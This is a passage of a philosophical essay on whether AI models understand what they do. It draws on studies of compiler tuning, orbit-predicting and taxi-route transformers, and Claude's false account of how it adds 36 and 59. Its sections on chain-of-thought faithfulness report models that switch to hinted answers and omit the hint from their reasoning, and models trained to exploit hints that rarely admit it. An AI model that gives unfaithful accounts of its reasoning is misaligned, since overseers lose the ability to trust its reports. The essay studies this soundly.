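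Poor measurements also make it harder to grade the explanations. If the model had attributed the speedup in jacobi-2d to earlier fetching of data, as Chacón Sartori himself does, a correct explanation could have counted as a failure, because none of the three measurements records that directly. Some of the 59% of explanations that failed may have been true.

### How much does the experiment show?

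Chacón Sartori's title describes the compiler explanations as coherent, but he didn't measure coherence. He treats it as constant because the model had to fill in a structured form with its observations, hypothesis and chosen action. The entries in such a form can still contradict one another, even if every field is filled in.

He also does not state how large an improvement has to be to count as a success. The best result for jacobi-2d was a speedup of 1.0127 times, which would cut a 10-second run to about 9.87 seconds. Timings on a real computer can vary by that much from run to run, although he repeated each measurement 20 times to reduce the problem. If any improvement counts, a change that does nothing will appear to succeed about half the time, which makes the 72% success rate less impressive.

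His appendix also contains an unexplained discrepancy. In a separate compiler test, he varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, and average action success never rose above 33%. If that were the true figure, and explanation success were still 41%, the model's explanations would have been right more often than its changes worked.

The two tasks may also have used different standards for explanations. For jacobi-2d, the model predicted that cache misses would fall, and they didn't. In the training example, it correctly explained a problem that had already shown up in the measurements, which is easier than predicting what will fix one.

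The sample is small. Chacón Sartori tested ten programs in the compiler task, but for training he describes only one network tuned over ten rounds. If he ran this once, the 60% and 90% figures represent six and nine rounds. He reports that the difference between the tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but successive rounds on one network aren't independent trials, because a bad change in one round creates the problem the model has to diagnose in the next.

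The model's explanation of jacobi-2d was still clearly wrong, since cache misses barely changed, but it's doubtful whether the model had much success to explain. The training example is stronger because a 52% increase in error is too large to mistake for noise. Together, the two examples make it reasonable to score a model's actions and explanations separately, but they don't establish that poor measurements produce one kind of mismatch and good measurements the other. The mismatch may not be permanent, since letting the models reason for longer cut its frequency from 50% to 20%, though it didn't make the programs any faster.

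### Was the success lucky?

Chacón Sartori describes the jacobi-2d result as epistemic luck, a term he takes from Pritchard. The standard example is someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. He also cites Ernest Sosa's distinction between a performance that succeeds and one that succeeds *because of* the performer's competence.

But this fits badly with his own account of why the model succeeded. If the advice it absorbed about compilers is generally good, then following that advice is a kind of competence, and its successes are no luckier than those of the people who drained marshes, whose method worked repeatedly. Their false explanation hurt them when they had to decide what to do next. Someone who believed in bad air might close the windows at night, which would help a little, or burn incense, but would see no reason to empty the rain barrel. Similarly, a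 model that wrongly believes it has reduced cache misses may keep looking for ways to reduce them further.

He also argues that the model's actions are not properly based on its explanations. Philosophers say that a belief is *based* on a reason when the person holds it because of that reason, and he extends the idea to actions. In his view, understanding requires coherence, grounding and this kind of basing. Yet nothing in the experiment tests for basing. The people who drained marshes did so because they believed in bad air, so an action can be based on a false explanation and still work. The model may likewise have chosen vectorisation because it expected fewer cache misses. To find out, one would have to change its hypothesis and see whether it chose differently. (Whether a model's account of its own reasoning is accurate is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

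There is some reason to expect a language model's explanations to match its actions less closely than a person's do. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury gives a single verdict. They argue that a model's outputs similarly come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. When a person explains something well, we can usually presume she can also predict and control it well. In a model, one mechanism may produce the explanation and another the action.

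Nearly everyone who writes about understanding-why would deny that the model understood why jacobi-2d ran faster, because it identified the wrong cause. Non-factivists such as Elgin can agree. She allows falsehoods that reveal something about their target, but the explanation about cache misses revealed nothing about this program. Someone who equated understanding with getting good results would have to say the model understood, but most ability-based accounts require more than good results. Alison Hills, for example, requires a person to be able to infer what follows from the reason. The model's reason implies that the program could not have got faster if cache misses had stayed the same, but the program did get faster while cache misses stayed the same.

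Philosophers would divide differently over the training example. A factivist can credit the model with understanding why the training became unstable, since it named the right cause. Hills might agree, depending on what else the model could do, because most of the abilities she lists concern explaining and inferring. If grasping a system is like working a lever and anticipating what will move, as Grimm suggests, the model fell short, because it wrongly expected capping the gradients to help. Perhaps it is like a doctor who understands a disease but not the treatment. Chacón Sartori points out that such a doctor usually knows she can't cure the patient and can refer him to someone else, whereas the model recommended its treatment as confidently as ever.

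### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Some systems predict very well but give no explanation in words, so researchers have to work out what, if anything, the systems have learned about the causes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where a planet would be next almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Kepler could also predict orbits, using his ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why planets move in ellipses, with a law that gives the force F between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r:

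F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a new task. The task was to predict the force on a planet. They then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, and none was Newton's. One was

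F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance from its star cuts the force on it to a quarter. In this formula and two of the others, the force does not depend on distance.

As a control, they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses and positions, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time. So the task was possible, although the control had an advantage because it received the quantities in the law. The five formulas need careful interpretation because the search program always returns a formula. If the network's force predictions were simply bad, the program would fit a different strange formula to each sample, even if the network used no law.

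They also tried three language models that could certainly have stated Newton's law: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and the forces at ten of them, with the forces labelled only as "outcomes", and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor.

Two groups have since challenged the conclusion about the orbit network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. The researchers repeated the experiment and also trained a probe to read the force from the network's activations *before* fine-tuning. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe that read only the raw positions, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's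 computation. For the fine-tuned network's own predictions, it was 0.05. In the fine-tuning data the researchers reconstructed, every star had the same mass, and they think this led the network to discard what it had learned about speed and distance.

This may well explain why the network predicted forces poorly for our own solar system. It explains the five strange laws less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues used about 9,000 other systems for that test, with stars between half and five times the sun's mass. A probe can also find information that a network never uses. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained the expected 1/r² term, but also an extra term that is not in Newton's law.

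*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original network's failure to the way it received positions. The researchers who built it had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together. It only partly learned this, and a network that can't measure distance is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

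When Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, what the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. A network that saw 100 encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network that saw only two encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Newton's laws explain why two positions can be enough. If the time step Δt is short, then

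next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network limited to two positions has to calculate something like the force. (Every star in these simulations had the same mass. If the masses had varied, the network would have needed at least a third position to work out how strong the star's pull was.)

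The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that had learned the force, so an evaluator who chose between them by accuracy would choose the first. But a network that has learned Kepler's ellipses has learned something true about the shape of orbits, and it lacks the cause rather than having a false one.

On the original evidence, a factivist should say that the orbit network didn't understand why planets move as they do, but could allow that it understood something about how they move. A non-factivist can't defend the five laws as useful falsehoods, because they weren't useful for anything. De Regt and Gijsbers might be impressed by the orbit predictions, but their test of effectiveness applies to a theory that somebody uses to make sense of a phenomenon, and it is unclear what the theory would be here. The fine-tuning test suits an ability-based account,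 because it measures whether the network can apply what it has learned to a new question, and the network failed it. If Internò and colleagues are right, someone with a model-based account could credit the same network with part of Newton's law.

### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

An earlier experiment with taxi routes seemed to show something similar. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southeast". Some models learned from the shortest routes and others from random ones. When given new pairs of points, the models produced drivable routes 96% to 99% of the time.

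That doesn't show that they had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, even though it has no record of the board.

So they used a harder test. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes, heading for the same place, have the same possible next moves, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. The true map would score 1 on this test. The model trained on random routes scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding the same rate of random errors to correct routes gave a much better map, so occasional slips didn't seem to explain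 the result. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa describes the model as "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn".

Detours also led to invalid routes. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-route model did much better, with about half of its routes valid even when three moves in four were replaced.

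Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate street map inside the random-route model. From its activations, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. For 89% of the streets they tested, they could also work out which intersection the taxi would reach next. To check that the model used this map, they changed its record of the taxi's position to a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model chose the move that was right from the new position. It made that move in 8% of tests when they inserted random intersections instead.

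The model went wrong because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections in activations with only 1,600 dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the taxi's current position is weak, another intersection can become more active, and the model then picks a move that would be legal there. Many of these errors still produce legal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations. For example, if the model confuses two intersections where the taxi can only go north or east, the move it picks will still be legal.

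The signal was weakest late in a long ride when the destination was still far away, which almost never happened in training. Points in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the training routes. For a similar reason, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the pairs of points in the test, so that failures would reflect the map and not the difficulty of planning a long route. The coherence test had the same problem. The model correctly represented both taxis at the same corner in all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 on which it failed.

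When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support their explanation, but 28% of the detour rides still failed, even with the researchers continually strengthening that signal.

Their positive result applies only to models trained on random routes. In the two models trained on shortest routes, one of them with some variation in the routes, they could identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections to the same standard. These models did represent the direction of the destination, and they may also store some positions in a form that the researchers' methods can't read. But they almost always failed the detour test, so the simplest explanation is that Vafa and colleagues were right about them.

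In 2024, a non-factivist could have pointed to the random-route model as a system that found its way around a city with a false map. After the reanalysis, that example no longer works, because the model's success seems to come from a map that is mostly true. Ross would expect roughly this, since he thinks understanding always consists of the true parts. A factivist with a model-based account can now say that the model understands Manhattan's street plan fairly well, much as a New Yorker understands it even when she is lost in fog.

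An ability-based account is less generous, because a model that often gets lost lacks an ability we expect of someone who understands a city. But the shortest-route model is a problem for that account too. It finds the shortest route for an ordinary trip 97% of the time, which the random-route model doesn't attempt. Although the shortest-route model has the worse map, it would be more useful to a passenger in a hurry unless the taxi came to a closed road.

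## What does a false account of its own reasoning show about a model?

The taxi model outputs only directions, so it can't explain how it produces them. A language model will usually give an explanation when asked how it solved a problem, and researchers can sometimes check that explanation by looking inside the model.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. The researchers gave the model the sum 36 + 59, which it answered without writing out any steps, and traced how it got 95.

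They found several pathways working in parallel. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave something near 92. Another used only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. Neither pathway could have solved the problem alone, but together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

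The researchers then asked Claude how it got its answer. It replied that it had added the 6 and the 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. When the researchers traced the sum again within this longer conversation, they found the same pathways as before.

Claude's reply is valid arithmetic, since carrying the 1 does give 95. It is false only as a report of how Claude got the answer.

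Anthropic suggests this happens because Claude learned to explain sums from text written by people, who carry digits, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the method.

Even on short prompts, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The model could in principle be carrying a 1 in the part the method misses. But the researchers also tested the last-digit pathway by interfering with it. In a related task, Claude had to complete the date of a journal article, which meant adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. When they replaced the internal signal for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

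It matters which method Claude used because the two methods can fail on different sums, even though both give 95 for 36 + 59. A pupil who forgets to carry will get 36 + 59 wrong but not 31 + 42, which has nothing to carry. If Claude's pathways combine as simply as described, a poor estimate could make either answer wrong. For example, if Claude estimated 31 + 42 as 67, it could answer 63 instead of 73, because 63 is closer to the estimate. Anyone who believed Claude's account would not think to check that sum.

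Claude's accounts of its own working are sometimes true. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and researchers found that it had computed a matching intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

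### Reasons that models leave out

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that it can omit what decided the answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option on new questions too, but gave other reasons for their choices in the chain of thought. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are long obsolete.

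Companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic tested two such models by adding hints to exam questions and selecting the cases where the hint changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. The team also found that models taught by further training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

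Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which favoured the same wrong answer. One hint moved that answer to position A, and the other five were written. With the written hints, the models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of runs. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate was almost unrelated to model size.

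The rates also depended on who was judging. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as his main judge and compared it with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
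| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A keyword search counts any reasoning that mentions what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor but supports the answer with chemistry is hard to classify. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, and Young thinks his more explicit hints partly explain the difference. The percentages vary with the test and the scoring method, so they aren't fixed properties of a model.

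Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a single run is weak evidence of what influenced its answer. Young used settings that reduce this randomness, but he ran each prompt only once.

Users often see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 88% of the time and in the final answer about 29% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword count can't show whether models suppress what they have recognised, as Young concludes, or leave it out because a short answer omits most of the reasoning anyway.

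### People who explain themselves wrongly

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their experiments, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In Turpin's experiment, the models that favoured the first option similarly gave other reasons for their choice.

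*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an objection that Smith and Miller raised in 1978. Nisbett and Wilson had compared what individuals said with an effect that appears only across a group. If position had made no difference, about 25% of the shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the right. So perhaps only 15 of every 40 who chose it did so because of its position, and the other 25 were right to deny it. This is less of a problem with models, because an experimenter can give the same model the same question with and without a hint, but can't have a shopper make a first choice again.

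Split-brain patients provide a clearer case. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that the half of his brain that controls speech saw a chicken's claw and the other half saw a snowy scene. The patient then pointed to a picture of a chicken with one hand and a picture of a shovel with the other. When the researchers asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produced this explanation had not seen the snow.

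People with intact brains can be just as inventive. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at most about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and one praised the woman's earrings although the woman in the photograph originally chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness. The hint that models acknowledged least often in Young's study is quite similar, because the model is told that it chose an answer it didn't choose.

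None of these people misunderstood their subject. The patient knew what shovels are for, and a shopper who was wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings may still have known a lot about them. It would be unfair to conclude that Claude doesn't understand addition from its false account of carrying the one alone, when we wouldn't conclude the same about a person.

But it doesn't make models' self-reports any more trustworthy. It suggests that self-report was always a poor test of what caused an answer, for people as well. Teachers can still use it because, when they ask a pupil to explain a sum, they mostly want to know whether the pupil has a method that works, rather than what caused the answer. If the pupil did the sum on paper, the teacher can also see the carried 1 above the tens column.

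### Explanations that help to predict

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models fall for fewer hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, devised a test that doesn't require tricking the model. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then has to say what the first will decide about a similar patient, who differs in at most two respects. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measure

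gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is a third, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior, with gains from 11% to 37%. This is evidence that self-explanations contain information about what a model will do. Some of the remaining prediction errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly.

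For each model whose failures the researchers analysed, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

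The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. (They counted Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 as separate families.) These substitutes provided about 90% of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues think the rest, a gain of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, comes from a model's knowledge of itself. But the gain could also arise without such knowledge. A model that gives great weight to chest pain in its diagnoses may also tend to mention chest pain when it makes up an explanation. Its explanation would then fit its other decisions better than another model's would, even if it had no access to how it reached any of them.

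The test measures what a model's answers depend on, not how the model works them out. Claude's explanation about carrying would score well, because anyone who believed it would predict most of Claude's sums correctly. This kind of test may be enough for medical diagnosis. If a model says that a patient's age decided the diagnosis, the doctor mainly wants to know whether a younger patient would have received a different one.

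Models can learn to answer such what-if questions about themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd mistakes and investigated each by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a short function that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

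They then trained models to predict the effect of edits like this on their own behaviour, and the models improved on cases they hadn't seen. But in a comparison of two small models, each learned to predict the other just as well as itself from the same data. The models seem to have learned about themselves as an outsider would. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It describes models that learned to explain their original behaviour, while the same training slightly changed how they behaved. Their explanations matched the changed behaviour, although the training examples still described the original.

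*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how a text would have to differ for them to judge it differently. Larger models more often proposed edits that did change their decisions. Asking for a rationale to guide the edit made the edits look more like a person's, but those edits changed the decision less often.

### Can a model observe its own working?

Even a true self-report may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned to do so in training. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore counts a self-report as introspection only if it is causally connected to the model's internal state.

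Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for such a connection by adding the signal for a concept directly to Claude's activations. Claude could sometimes tell that something had changed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that models in this kind of test notice only that something is odd. They ran the test on four open models and added a condition in which they used a prompt to push the model towards a concept, without changing its activations directly. The models often reported interference anyway. This weakens the case for introspection, though the researchers couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

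The clearest evidence of what separates true self-reports from false ones comes from a small artificial task in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). The researchers trained the model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, including Gregor Samsa, who was buying a washing machine. Each character had secret weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, and preferred the option with the highest weighted total. They showed the model only the right choices, then asked it to state the weights. They had picked the weights at random, so the model could not guess them from common sense.

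Early in training, the model already chose well, and the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights. But the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. The second correlation rose to 0.83 later in training, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The researchers then compared 32 versions of the model that reported well with 32 that reported badly. The model processes text in 64 successive layers. In the versions that reported badly, what they had learned about a character mattered most to their choices at layer 49, but most to their reports at layer 38. In the versions that reported well, it mattered most to both at layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues think that reports become accurate when the model stores the preferences early enough that its existing machinery for putting things into words can use them. They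 got much better reports from a smaller model that had reported badly by training only its early layers.

### Four conditions for understanding

These results fit Queloz and Beckmann's view that a model contains many partly independent mechanisms, so its explanations and its actions may rest on different ones. They call such a model polyphonic. Claude's explanation of addition had little to do with how it added, and GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme that it then failed to follow.

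Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose a definition of understanding that doesn't assume that everything a model can do with a subject comes from a single source. Their definition relies on what they call sound circuitry, the parts of a model that mirror the subject's relevant structure closely enough to give reliably correct answers when the model uses them. On this definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it meets four conditions.

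The circuitry has to be present in the model, and the problem has to activate it. A model may have good circuitry for a problem that stays inactive when the problem looks unfamiliar. The circuitry also has to be activated correctly. The taxi model failed at this step when it had a good map but lost track of its position on it. Finally, the circuitry has to control the output. Some models contain a circuit that judges arguments by their logical form, but mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can outweigh it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is that all apples are vegetations.

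The definition works well on a medical example. Researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that the woman's symptoms activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that this activated representations of its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia representation, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a different diagnosis it had also represented. Claude's stated rationale named preeclampsia, so it matched how the model had reached its answer.

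It also rules out some successes. A version of the older model GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but it relied partly on the actors' names. Replacing an actor's name often reversed the classification.

By this definition, Claude understands 36 + 59. Each pathway is a crude shortcut on its own, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that shortcuts can form sound circuitry together, and these do. Whether Claude understands what it is explaining depends on the question. Its answer about carrying presumably comes from sound circuitry when someone asks how to add two numbers, but the same answer is false when someone asks how Claude itself added them. It would therefore be clearer to say that Claude understands the sum than that it "understands what it is doing" when it adds.

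A more serious problem is that a pocket calculator seems to count as understanding addition. Its circuits mirror the structure of addition, the keys activate those circuits correctly, and the circuits control the display. Queloz and Beckmann could accept this, because they want people to use the concept of understanding to decide which outputs to trust, and people are right to trust calculators. But most philosophers would expect a system that understands addition to do more than add. Alison Hills, for example, would expect it to explain the answer and give reasons for it. Queloz and Beckmann can't easily require this, because they treat explaining and doing as separate abilities that each need their own test.

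They can also answer the worry that a model might be right once by luck. They distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry activates and controls what the model does. A model can have deep understanding that often fails to affect its answers.

### Applying the definition to the largest models

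Nobody can yet reconstruct everything that happens inside a leading model. When Anthropic published the addition case, researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A doctor with a puzzling patient can't wait that long, and evidence from earlier patients won't establish that the model is using the same circuits correctly in the new case.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that evidence about the four conditions comes in degrees, and that researchers can study one kind of task without reconstructing the whole model. Some small models have formed sound circuitry, so networks of this type can do so, and there is some evidence that larger ones are better at finding general rules. Developers also increasingly publish findings about how new models work internally. Without such findings, Queloz and Beckmann suggest giving the model unfamiliar problems, changing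 details that shouldn't matter, and checking that it responds to details that should.

These are sensible tests, but the paper's own argument limits what the results can establish. It holds that behaviour alone can't distinguish a shallow understanding held firmly from a deep one held weakly, and for the largest models, behaviour is often most of the evidence available.

It is also much easier to show that a model meets the conditions than that it doesn't. In GPT-2, researchers searched twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task, and found several sets with little overlap. Whichever connection they excluded, the model had another way of doing the task. So if the circuitry researchers know about is inactive, the model may be using other sound circuitry that they haven't found. Queloz and Beckmann rightly warn against concluding too quickly that a model doesn't understand,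 but for a very large model it is hard to see what would ever justify that conclusion.

### What the false account does show

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that its explanation didn't draw on the process that produced its answer, though Claude may still contain usable information about that process. Qwen3-32B, for example, had learned Gregor Samsa's preferences well enough to choose his washing machine before it could report them. But an account that names the wrong method isn't an understanding of the right one, and no one can learn from it how Claude adds. Even a non-factivist such as Elgin should agree, because the story about carrying isn't a simplification of what Claude did.

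The same account is mild evidence that Claude understands addition, because it accurately describes a valid method and applies it correctly to the numbers in question. A model that claimed to have added 6 and 9 to make 14 would show less understanding of addition, even if that was really what it had done.

Young's hints differ because they always favoured a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly, then switches when it reads that a professor disagrees, and defends the new answer with an argument about chemical bonds that never mentions the professor. The argument misrepresents the model's reasons, and it must also contain a chemistry error, since its conclusion is false. The model's first answer suggests that it had some understanding of the chemistry. If so, one sentence about a professor was enough to override that understanding.

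## Does a good explanation show that a model understands?

Examiners ask pupils to explain their answers because an explanation is harder to fake than an answer, which a pupil can guess or copy from a neighbour. But a language model can fake an explanation fairly well, for example by changing its answer to please a professor and then defending the new answer with a plausible argument about chemical bonds. An evaluator who sees only the argument has to decide how much it shows about what the model understands.

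### One explanation instead of a thousand questions

Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham give a mathematical argument for testing understanding through explanations in *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which has the same title as Janvid's paper. They define understanding purely by how well a person or machine answers questions. On their definition, a person or machine understands arithmetic if its average mark across all arithmetic questions is above some pass mark, such as 70%, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer.

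It takes a lot of questions to check that ridiculous answers are rare. Suppose an evaluator wants a model to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. The model can then give one only about once in 2,000 questions. If it answers n random questions and none of the answers is ridiculous, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

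For 1,000 questions this comes to 0.3%, which is nearly six times too high. She would need almost 6,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. If a person graded each answer for $10, grading 10,000 answers would cost $100,000, and she would have to pay that again for the next version of the model.

Explanations can reduce the number of questions an evaluator needs to ask. When a pupil explains how she multiplied 23 by 47, her teacher also learns how she would multiply 31 by 86. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine an exam with equal numbers of questions about multiplication and literature. If the model supplies a correct method for multiplication, the evaluator can ask all her questions about literature. She is then unsure about only half the exam, which halves the margin of error on the average mark. Without the explanation, she would need four times as many questions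 to achieve this.

A false explanation can be as informative as a true one. If a pupil explains that you add fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators, his teacher can predict which sums he will get wrong.

But as Leyton-Brown and Shoham state, the argument assumes that the model used the method it describes and that it applies this method reliably to every question the method covers. The first assumption fails for Claude's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59, since Claude did the sum another way.

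They also want the explanation to be an exact procedure, such as a program or an equation, and they illustrate the danger of prose with a conversation they had with ChatGPT in November 2023. In the problem they discussed, one event, B, took place during another, A, and a third, C, began after A began and finished before B finished. These facts don't determine whether B or C began first. ChatGPT listed them in order and concluded that B did. When they asked if it was sure, it listed the facts again and concluded that C did. Each explanation looked orderly, and anyone who saw only one might have been satisfied.

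### Why exams work for people

The second assumption, that a model will apply what it has explained, is easier to test than the first. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking models to define a concept and then use it.

Examiners never ask every possible question about a concept. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a few are enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, somebody may think that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the usual rule is five, seven and five. That person will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so an examiner can catch the mistake with one well-chosen poem.

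Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. To define this exactly, they treat each way of interpreting a concept as a function f, which labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). There is one correct interpretation, f\*, and a set F_h of all the interpretations that human beings might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if

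f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, together imply that f = f\*

and no smaller part of S would do the same job.

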